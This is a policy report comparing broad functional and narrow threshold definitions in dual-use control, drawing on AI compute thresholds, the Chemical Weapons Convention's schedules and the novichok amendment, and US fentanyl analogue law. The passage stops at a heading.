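# Broad functional and narrow threshold definitions in the control of dual-use AI

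## What does a control definition decide, and how can it go wrong?

A technology is dual-use when it has both peaceful and seriously harmful uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and in the First World War it was the first toxic chemical armies used on a large scale. Software that finds security holes in a network helps the owner close them and an intruder get in. The AI models behind today's chatbots can help a biologist with vaccine research, and many governments worry that the same models could help someone make a pathogen. States control such technologies through treaties, licenses and export rules, and in the last few years through laws specifically about AI.

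The legal meaning of "dual-use" is often narrower. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, EU export law defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Other legal texts define the term by the difference between peaceful and non-peaceful uses, or by the recipient's intent. A regulator could not base a control on the civil-and-military test alone, because nearly everything meets it, including trucks, laptops and fertilizer. The regulator also has to add a statement of scope that specifies what needs a license, a safety test or a report.

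*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into four parts: what a regulation covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it starts to apply. A control definition decides the first part, called "material scope". Anyone whose item meets the definition has to comply or find an exemption, even if the item is harmless, while people with dangerous items that fall outside it have no duties under that law.

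### Six ways to write a definition

Legislators have six main forms to choose from.

- A named list covers only the items it names one by one. Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, which the European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) describes as the Union's common list of controlled items, works largely this way.
- A structural class covers every item with a stated structure. US law controls fentanyl-related substances, chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, by the shape of the molecule.
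- A similarity test covers whatever is close enough to an item already under control. US drug law has one for chemicals "substantially similar" to a drug on its schedules, the official lists that sort drugs by strictness of control.
- A functional class covers items by what they do or can do. One definition that Schuett recommends takes in any automatic processing of images of faces in order to identify, verify or categorize people.
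- A purpose criterion covers any item that someone holds or uses for a banned purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose.
- A numeric threshold covers whatever passes a number. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, cite the US limit on lead in children's products: 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach.

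Structural, similarity and functional definitions are all class definitions, so they cover items that no official has named, including items that nobody has made yet. Laws also mix the forms. Many entries in the EU's Annex I pair an item's name with a technical parameter, such as a machine tool's accuracy, so the list contains many small thresholds.

Whether a definition is functional or numeric does not settle how broad it is. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by function, as software that can generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and the result was very broad. Schuett judges definitions of this kind highly over-inclusive because they cover systems that need no regulation, such as programs that play games. Yet Schuett's own sample clause also relies on function, and it covers only facial recognition systems for law enforcement that are based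 on supervised learning, which means training on labeled examples. A ban on software that designs nerve agents would also be functional, and it would be even narrower.

How much a threshold definition covers depends on where the number is set. AI laws often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. A threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which a single modern data-center chip can perform in a few days, would cover student projects. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and few companies have that many. An objection that a law is too broad is therefore not enough, by itself, to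 justify replacing its functional definition with a threshold.

### Misfit and what it costs

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for some reason behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for the principle that only responsible people should drive. The rule is over-inclusive when it covers a harmless case, such as a careful fifteen-year-old who is barred from driving, and under-inclusive when it misses a harmful one, such as a reckless adult who gets a license.

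Better drafting can reduce such misfits but cannot end them. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result. If they set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, they are using a rule of thumb. Larger categories are more likely than smaller ones to include cases they should leave out and to miss cases they should include. A rule that fits perfectly when legislators pass it may still go wrong in circumstances they could not have imagined, which is a worry with any technology that changes quickly.

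Another of Schauer's examples is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Read literally, the rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and lets in a bear or a pig. Two more costs arise once people respond to the rule. Suppose a regular who can't bring a terrier brings a ferret instead, and it bites other guests. This is an evasion cost, the harm from items that people redesign, dilute or substitute so that they fall outside a definition. If the owner then makes an exception for guide dogs, blind customers have to carry papers and wait at the door, and somebody buys a harness online and walks in with an untrained pet. These are exemption costs, which include both the burden on lawful users who need permission and the harm that the exemption lets through.

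Over-inclusion is usually easier to correct on the spot than under-inclusion. Schauer observes that an official who exempts a guide dog from a "no dogs" rule seems to assert less authority than one who extends the rule to bears, though this impression depends on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse. In dual-use control, a licensing office can often waive a requirement, but adding an item usually takes a new rule or statute, and the item stays legal until then. Drafters who fear a severe harm therefore have a reason to define broadly and exempt afterwards, accepting a greater burden of exemptions in return for less evasion. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many lawful users the definition catches and how well officials screen the exemptions.

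### When the content of the law gets fixed

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to police to "ensure safe driving" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance, while standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess what the law requires before acting and a court has to decide afterwards. Legislators bear the cost of creating a law once, but the cost of using it recurs, so the case for a rule is stronger when the same question comes up often.

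Named lists and numeric thresholds are at the rule end. A similarity test is near the other end, because a chemist may not know whether a new compound is "substantially similar" to a controlled one until a jury has heard expert testimony and decided. Purpose criteria also leave much to judgment after the fact, since somebody has to establish what the holder intended.

Kaplow (2012) in *General Characteristics of Rules* separates this question of timing from how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior. A list can have five entries or five thousand, and a compute threshold can be one number or a table of numbers for different kinds of model. Coarser rules fit individual cases less well, but finer ones take more work to write and read.

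Kaplow also argues that when people can easily work out how the law applies to their plans, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. This favors lists and thresholds where most people mean to comply. However, the minority who do not can use a precise line to see exactly what remains legal. A vague standard gives them less to design around, but it also leaves honest chemists and developers unsure what is allowed.

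### Schuett's requirements

Schuett turns these concerns into six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from EU and US law. The definition must not be over-inclusive, which in the EU follows from the principle that government action be proportionate. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will fail to achieve its aim. It must be precise and understandable, because people have a right to know what the law requires of them. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and ordinary information, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

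Schuett then scores four possible bases for an AI law. "Yes" means that the basis meets the requirement.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach (how developers made it) | Application (what people use it for) | Capability (what it can do) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
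| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett acknowledges that the scores are one author's judgment. None of the four bases avoids under-inclusion. Schuett recommends combining elements, as in the facial recognition clause, to reduce over-inclusion and make the definition more precise. But requiring several elements at once tends to worsen under-inclusion. For example, a police facial recognition system built with a different technique would escape the clause. Schuett reads the Commission's 2021 proposal as already combining elements in a similar way. In this reading, its general definition of AI was an "empty shell", and two annexes set the real scope, one listing techniques and the other high-risk applications.

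The capability column is probably too favourable for dual-use dangers. Schuett's example of a precise capability is whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, which has a yes-or-no answer, but how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a matter of degree. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that test results for general-purpose models depend heavily on how people prompt and adapt them, so the same model can pass in one setup and fail in another. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a definition match a feature that authorities can observe or find in documents. Few dangerous capabilities meet that standard as easily as a count of operations does.

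### Proxies, and how people adapt to them

The appeal of a number is that officials can check it. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity of interest with a set value, and give more regulatory scrutiny to the entities that pass it. They sort the possible quantities for AI into four groups:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
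- costs, such as training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- impact, such as the number of users.

Every threshold has an arbitrary edge, because most risks rise smoothly while a threshold cuts at one point. Many thresholds also rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger, and proxies differ a great deal in how closely they track it. A limit on lead concentration tracks the harm quite well because lead is itself the poison. Training compute does no harm in itself, and it matters only because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models may be easier to misuse.

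Regulators accept distant proxies for practical reasons. Bommasani and colleagues name three: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and prepare to comply. It learns test results only once the model exists, and the number of users only after release, which is too late for a duty about how to handle training data. Verification matters because companies that judge for themselves whether a law applies to them may conclude that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York, where they suggest this led to widespread non-compliance.

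A law based on a distant proxy for danger changes how people behave toward that proxy. Before the law exists, nobody has a reason to separate the proxy from the danger, and the two move together. Afterwards, the legal burden depends on the proxy, so the cheapest response is often to lower the proxy without reducing the danger. A toy maker can get under the lead limit only by removing lead, though another toxic metal might replace it. But a developer who reaches the same capability with less compute escapes a compute threshold with a model just as dangerous as before. The developer need not intend this, since using less compute saves money anyway.

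Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified organisms, which targeted crops altered with a particular laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. This gave them crops that had commercially useful traits but did not count as recombinant, and that may pose comparable or even greater risks. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such workarounds "perverse innovations". But breeders were using mutagenesis decades before the EU law, so the case is better evidence that producers will switch to an existing substitute than that they will invent one.

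Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that regulators should generally target the uses and consequences of AI systems rather than their technical specifications. A compute threshold, they argue, can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot. The problem is worse for general-purpose models. One model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and its technical properties reveal little about the risk of any one use. They concede in a footnote that over- and under-inclusion come from using rules instead of standards, and that technical specifications have these problems mainly because legislators tend to write them as rules. A sharp rule about uses would therefore also cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones.

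The strategy also has a timing problem, because regulation by use works best when someone can see the use and step in before the damage is irreparable. Wang and colleagues accept that this fails for some catastrophic risks, and they allow technical proxies as a last resort on three conditions: rules about use must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits must outweigh the harm the proxy does by missing dangerous systems and burdening safe ones. Bommasani and colleagues are somewhat more welcoming to thresholds in general, provided that the quantity suits the aim of the law and that regulators can replace the metric as well as the number. They are nearly as cautious about compute. They argue that it should not be used alone, and that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter for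 deciding which developers deserve a closer look.

Among dual-use dangers, the case for acting early looks strongest for biological weapons. Even there, Wang and colleagues separate two threats. Models may let non-experts make known pathogens, and they may help experts find deadlier ones. A test of how much a model helps beginners would be a poor guide to how much it helps specialists, so a regulator worried about both threats would probably need two definitions.

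## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention combine a ban by purpose with lists of chemicals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and binds 193 states. It uses purpose to decide what is banned and lists to decide what states must report. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the reports and sends inspectors.

Chlorine is in none of the Convention's three schedules, so a water company can buy and store it without informing the OPCW. The ban by purpose still covers it, and Heydenrych points out in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that using it to harm people is illegal. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out a chemical attack on the town of Douma in 2018 by dropping chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people.

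### The ban by purpose

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Its origin and method of production make no difference. Under the general purpose criterion, such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its intended use, type and quantity all fit a permitted purpose. The same goes for precursors, the ingredients for making one. Article II permits four groups of purposes:

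- peaceful work, including industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The condition about types and quantities matters because intent is hard to observe. A defense laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent can plausibly say that it is testing filters, but a laboratory with several tonnes cannot. The Convention sets no general limit above which that explanation is no longer believable, so this part of the definition is a standard rather than a rule.

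The legal status of tear gas depends on its use. Police may use it against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026, the British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, endorsed a Ukrainian investigation which concluded that Russia was using tear gas as a method of warfare in Ukraine.

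The treaty defines riot control agents by function, as any unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure. States must declare the ones they hold for riot control. To help them, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, reviewed 60 candidates and advised that 17 fit the definition. The functional definition is therefore accompanied by a list, but the list is only advisory.

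### What the schedules decide

The schedules determine which chemicals states declare and where inspectors go. The OPCW's guide for diplomats, *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), reproduces the treaty's statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". States choose which chemicals to list by weighing each one's danger against peaceful industry's need for it.

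One criterion for Schedule 1, the strictest, is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. A chemical without such a history can also be listed if it poses a high risk. It may do so because its structure is close to that of a toxic chemical already in Schedule 1 and its properties are comparable or likely to be, because its toxicity and other properties would make it usable as a weapon, or because it can be used in the final step of making a Schedule 1 agent. The chemical should also have little or no permitted use.

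Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, because they are toxic or important in making other agents, and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for past weapons and other risky chemicals that industry may produce on a large scale. States "take into account" these guidelines when they draft the lists, so they work under a standard, while the finished lists give chemical companies something closer to a rule.

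Numeric thresholds sit inside each schedule. The figures below come from the Convention's Verification Annex.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful use | Yearly amount above which a site must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Little or none | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for protective work |
| 2 | The incapacitating agent BZ; many precursors | Limited | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
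| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale, as in plastics and nylon | 30 tonnes |

Separate concentration limits determine when a mixture is covered. A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. For a maker of phosgene, by contrast, listing mostly means paperwork and an occasional inspection. Listing a chemical unnecessarily is therefore much less burdensome than it would be if the lists set the limits of the ban.

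### One entry, many chemicals

The three schedules have only 47 numbered entries, but many of these cover families of chemicals. A family entry describes a fixed molecular core and specifies which groups of atoms may be attached at certain positions. Some positions allow only a few named groups, and others allow any group up to a stated size. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains that every possible combination in a family entry counts as listed unless the entry explicitly exempts it. An entry with three variable positions and four permitted groups at each would cover up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chemicals, whether or not anyone had ever made them.

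Exemptions work the other way, by name. One very broad family in Schedule 2, for instance, leaves out a single insecticide, fonofos.

Chemists and customs officers often identify substances by a registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogs known chemicals. Computers can match these numbers easily, but the Scientific Advisory Board has advised against relying on them alone, because a newly made member of a family may not have one yet. Versions of a chemical that differ only in their isotopes (heavier or lighter forms of the same element) or in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms can also have different numbers from the one printed in the schedule, and the Board advises treating them all as scheduled. A company that checked its inventory only against the printed numbers could miss chemicals that it has to declare.

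According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, states had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, about 6% of the 35,942 in the OPCW's online database. Most of the chemicals that the family entries cover have never appeared in a declaration, as one would expect of definitions that cover chemicals before industry makes them.

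### The 2019 amendment

On March 4, 2018, former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A second incident with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury on June 30, led to a woman's death. The Convention already banned both uses, but the chemical was not on any of its schedules, so a laboratory holding it did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 agent.

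Kelle (2022) explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* why the gap had lasted so long. Writers had discussed secret Soviet nerve agents for years, and the Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, but it found nothing it could verify, and the published structures contradicted one another. A definition of a chemical family can cover chemicals that nobody has made, but its drafters still have to know roughly what to describe.

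The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia proposed a different package in November. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, approved the three-country proposal. It rejected Russia's, largely because OPCW staff judged that one of its five items did not meet the Schedule 1 guidelines. States then had 90 days to object. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states.

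Russia revised its package, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. Together they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. This was the first update to the lists, as the OPCW's director-general noted in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

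Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. According to Kelle, OPCW tests identified a nerve agent that combined features of several newly scheduled chemicals but was not itself in any schedule. The general purpose criterion still banned its use, as the Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) makes clear.

The schedule was under-inclusive, but the agent's makers were not necessarily evading it. They may have developed the agent long before the amendment, and assassins would not have declared it even if it had been listed. An incomplete schedule matters more for detecting a state program or a diverted industrial stock, because a missing declaration or a mismatched figure could be the first warning.

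### Plants that make unscheduled chemicals

A third kind of definition is broader than the schedules but narrower than the general ban. Under Part IX of the Verification Annex, a state must declare any site that synthesized more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" in the previous year. This class includes nearly every carbon compound that chemists can identify individually. A lower limit of 30 tonnes applies to a plant making any one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that are common in chemical weapons and also in pesticides and medicines. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as fuels, are exempt.

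Operators report each site's location, main activities and approximate output, but they need not name each chemical. The larger sites are open to inspection. The aim is to identify plants that could switch to making weapons, so tonnage serves as a proxy for capacity.

It is a crude proxy. It covers many ordinary factories but misses a small workshop making a few kilograms of an unlisted nerve agent, which could kill many people. It also excludes chlorine plants, because chlorine contains no carbon.

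### What inspectors can check

On paper, the purpose criterion extends the ban to any toxic chemical, but governments still argue about what it covers. In February 2026, the United Kingdom and four other European states announced that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia denies this. According to the Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*, it has also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention and that the OPCW therefore cannot consider the matter.

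The legal argument looks weak. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that toxins are chemicals even though they come from living things, and so they meet the Article II definition. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, likewise told reporters in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* that any toxic chemical can formally come under the Convention. But ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins in the schedules, so routine declarations and inspections would probably never have revealed epibatidine.

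The same problem affects every unscheduled chemical. At a plant that handles a scheduled chemical, an inspector can compare the declared amount with the contents of the tanks and the sales records. An unscheduled chemical usually has no declared amount to check, so somebody has to judge whether the holder's stated purpose is genuine.

Under the Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected violator, whatever the chemical. But states have been reluctant to use this power, and in Syria they relied on specially created investigations instead. After the Salisbury poisoning, the United Kingdom asked the OPCW to analyze samples and did not invoke the treaty's formal procedure for clarifying suspicions. In these cases, the purpose criterion was used to judge an attack that had already happened.

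Even when chemicals can be counted, counting them is difficult. About 90 states submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a Scientific Advisory Board working group. A declaration can run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and staff have to type in the non-standard ones. Nobody can verify about 70% of import and export data, according to Heydenrych.

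### AI-designed chemicals

The working group spent 2025 studying how AI affects the Convention. At its September meeting, summarized in the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), members noted that software for planning chemical syntheses could find routes that avoid scheduled chemicals, and that AI could automate the design of new toxic agents. They thought automated laboratories posed a limited immediate risk because making and handling toxic chemicals still took considerable human skill. A researcher who had tried some AI-suggested syntheses told the group that some worked and others failed, partly because the suggestions were wrong.

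The final report, from March 2026, addresses the schedules more directly, warning that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. It adds that new synthesis routes using unscheduled ingredients could expose "blind spots" in verification. The report cites no study for the figure of thousands, but it describes an experiment, published by Urbina and colleagues in 2022, in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The experiment stopped at predictions, so it is unknown how many of the molecules would work as weapons.

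AI is a much bigger problem for the lists than for the ban. If a model proposes a molecule from a listed family, it is already scheduled. If the molecule belongs to no listed family, making it as a weapon is still illegal, but routine declarations will not reveal it. A new way to make a known agent may be harder for inspectors to deal with, because they lose the early warning that declared precursors provide, even though the agent itself is scheduled.

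States could respond by listing more chemicals. The Schedule 1 guidelines let them add a chemical closely related to a listed agent based on its expected properties, before anyone has used it. But they would need good evidence about chemicals that may exist only as computer models, and publishing an entry would point others toward the chemical.

The working group does not propose changing the schedules in any of its 16 recommendations. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, and say it leaves political considerations to the director-general and member states. The group recommends that the OPCW use AI to explore chemicals related to known agents, and that it keep a list of companies offering synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without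 an identity check.

It also calls for a set of warning signs of misuse. One is making new relatives of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", which would make purpose part of everyday monitoring. Heydenrych suggests going further by moving the Convention's implementation from a list-based to a risk-based approach, with AI searching trade and other data for unusual activity. That would help with chemicals that aren't on any schedule, but a suspicious pattern is harder to define in advance than a listed chemical, and companies would find it harder to know what might trigger an inspection. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, the United Kingdom called for states to update verification in light of new technology, including at the Convention's 2028 review conference.

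## How does drug law reach chemicals that no list names?

States took 22 years to first change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Drug schedules change far more often, because sellers have a commercial reason to offer substances that aren't listed yet. In 2013 acetyl fentanyl, a close relative of the painkiller fentanyl, appeared on the illegal US market. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned it by name, and a series of new relatives followed, according to the agency's fact sheet *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). By February 2018 the DEA had issued emergency bans on 17 of them and had found at least 492 overdose deaths in its reviews of those 17. Officials told Congress's audit office, the GAO, for its report *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) that each emergency ban typically took more than a year, and in that time more relatives appeared.

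Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have adopted or proposed four ways to cover a drug before anyone has named it.

| Method | The law covers a substance if | Who can tell in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity test (US Federal Analogue Act, 1986) | It resembles listed drugs in structure and effect, and someone intends people to consume it | Nobody for certain, until a jury decides |
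| Structural class (US order on fentanyl's relatives, 2018) | Its molecule fits a written description | A chemist who knows the structure |
| Effect test (UK Psychoactive Substances Act, 2016) | It can alter a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the nervous system | Usually anyone who has taken it, sometimes only a pharmacologist |
| Receptor class (US bill, 2019) | It activates the receptor through which morphine works | A laboratory that has run the test |

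### The Federal Analogue Act

US federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Fentanyl itself is in Schedule II because doctors prescribe it. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, tells courts to treat an analogue of a Schedule I or II drug as if it were in Schedule I, to the extent that someone intends it for human consumption. The definition of an analogue, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) quotes in full, has three clauses:

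- the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug;
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a Schedule I or II drug;
- a particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

The clauses defining an analogue are joined only by an "or" before the last one, which has caused a long dispute. If meeting any one clause is enough, a chemical with a structure like heroin's but no effect on the body is an analogue, and so is a drug that feels like cocaine but has an unrelated structure. The narrower reading always requires a similar structure, plus either a similar effect or a claim or intention that the chemical will have one.

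Courts have mostly used the narrower reading, which requires both similarities. In McFadden's case, the government accepted this reading and the Supreme Court assumed it was correct without deciding the question. *United States v. Makkar* (Gorsuch, 2015), an appeals court opinion, went further and treated both similarities as essential under the Act's plain language. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) still summarizes the test as similarity in "effect or chemical composition".

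The two similarities do not have to involve the same listed drug. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott* (2018), the defendants had imported mephedrone and a related stimulant from China. The prosecution's theory let the jury compare the chemicals' structure to one listed drug, methcathinone, and their effect to another, MDMA (ecstasy). The defendants objected to this "hybrid" theory, but the court found nothing in the Act's wording against it. Gorsuch had noticed the same approach in Makkar's case and left its legality open. The approach widens the Act's coverage considerably, since a new chemical can resemble one drug in the two schedules in structure and a different one in effect.

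The human consumption requirement works like a small purpose criterion, so the Act does not cover a factory that uses a similar chemical as a solvent. The requirement also explains why Stephen McFadden, who supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, often labeled them "not for human consumption". The jury convicted him despite the labels. He had compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth when marketing them to the store's owner.

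### One substance, different verdicts

Chemistry has no agreed measure of when two structures are "substantially similar", so each jury decides after hearing from experts. The two sides can agree on every fact about the molecules and still disagree about how much one difference matters. For example, a federal appeals court accepted in 2002 that the industrial solvent 1,4-butanediol was an analogue of the sedative GHB. It reasoned that both molecules are chains of four carbon atoms that differ on one side, and that the body turns the solvent into GHB. But a federal jury in Chicago found that the two structures were not similar enough.

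Federal prosecutors gave GAO another example, a substance that was an analogue in two cases but not in a third. A jury's verdict applies only to its own case, so the next trial starts over with new experts and jurors. Whether a substance is an analogue also depends partly on the defendant. The same powder may be an analogue when a dealer sells it as a substitute for ecstasy, but not when a chemical supplier sells it to a paint manufacturer.

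Evidence that a chemical acts like a listed drug is no firmer than evidence that its structure is similar. Officials from a drug task force program told GAO that there is no definitive test of a drug's effect because researchers cannot ethically give an unknown drug to people, so experts have to extrapolate. Some prosecutors said they avoid the Act when they can, charging for a listed drug instead if the seizure also contains one.

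### What a seller has to know

At McFadden's trial, the judge told the jury that it could convict if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant knew the substance was a controlled one, and it can do so in two ways:

- The defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was.
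- The defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without knowing that the law covers such things.

For the first route, prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence, such as a defendant's efforts to hide the business from the police. The Demott conspirators talked about "tanning sessions" on the phone, and their supplier labeled the shipments as a metal corrosion inhibitor. The Second Circuit read this route as requiring defendants to know that federal drug law controls the substance, but not to know the particular statute, since very few dealers could name one.

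The second route is harder to prove. Knowing that a powder is heroin is enough, but someone who knows that a powder is mephedrone must also know that it resembles listed drugs in both structure and effect. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal, who ran a convenience store in Oklahoma, had offered to let state officers test the incense they sold and to stop selling it until the results came in. Federal prosecutors apparently introduced no evidence that either man knew anything about its chemistry. The trial judge let the jury infer from the men's knowledge of a similar effect that they also knew of a similar structure. Gorsuch rejected the inference, pointing out that aspirin and Tylenol both relieve pain although most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The government's own chemists had called the inference unsound in an earlier case.

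The Supreme Court suggested that the knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness, because a person who knows that something is illegal has been warned. That reasoning covers the first route, where the defendant knows the product is illegal. But the Second Circuit observed that under the second route, a jury could apparently convict someone who reasonably believed the product was legal. Courts have still generally upheld the Act against vagueness challenges. But in 1992 a federal court in Colorado found the definition too vague to apply to a drug called AET, which the government then scheduled by name. Gorsuch wrote that the Act's long-term survival "may still remain to be seen".

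The Act therefore covers many chemicals but gives people poor notice of what it prohibits, and the burden of proof limits how much this breadth helps prosecutors. The mistakes that most harm public safety are probably failures to prosecute.

### Classes defined by structure

In February 2018 the United States stopped adding fentanyl's relatives one at a time. DEA (2018) placed the whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I for two years, defining it by five kinds of modification to fentanyl's molecule:

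- replacing the ring in the phenethyl group, at one end of the molecule, with another single ring;
- attaching certain listed groups of atoms to the phenethyl group;
- attaching certain listed groups to the piperidine ring in the middle;
- replacing the aniline ring with another single aromatic ring;
- replacing the propionyl group with another group of the same general type, called acyl.

A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl in one or more of these five ways. These differences can occur in 31 combinations, each with many choices of ring or group, so the class is finite but includes thousands of chemicals. Most may never have been made. The order excludes substances already scheduled by name and those approved or exempted under the law on medicines.

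DEA promised to publish the names of fentanyl-related substances as it identified them. *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl Related Substances* (2019) named five, effective from the date of the original order because they had been illegal since then. Lampe and Sacco (2023) explain in *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances* that the list informs people about some members of the class but doesn't limit it. A chemist who doesn't find a new compound on the list has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it is legal.

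The order was temporary because DEA needed a scientific evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services to issue a permanent one. The department doubted that it could evaluate thousands of substances, many of which nobody had identified. Congress had extended the order eight times by the end of 2022. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, made control of the class permanent by statute, without requiring an evaluation. Under the Act, absence from the published list "does not negate the control status of the substance".

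The class definition spares prosecutors a dispute between experts. If a laboratory finds that the molecule fits the description, they don't have to prove that it has any effect or that it was intended for human consumption. Civil rights and criminal justice groups told GAO that this takes away a real defense, since the accused can no longer argue that the substance is harmless. The prosecution must still prove knowledge, but it is enough that a dealer believes a powder is heroin, because he then knows it is a controlled substance.

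People who know a chemical's structure and can read the definition get fair notice, but people further down the supply chain get much less. In McFadden's case, the majority said that knowing the identity of a scheduled drug is enough for guilt, even if the defendant has no idea that it is scheduled. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with that part of the reasoning. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that are also used recreationally, and asked which one is controlled. The answer is hydrocodone. Few people would find it easier to tell whether an obscure relative of fentanyl is controlled from its name.

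### How often the structural definition is wrong

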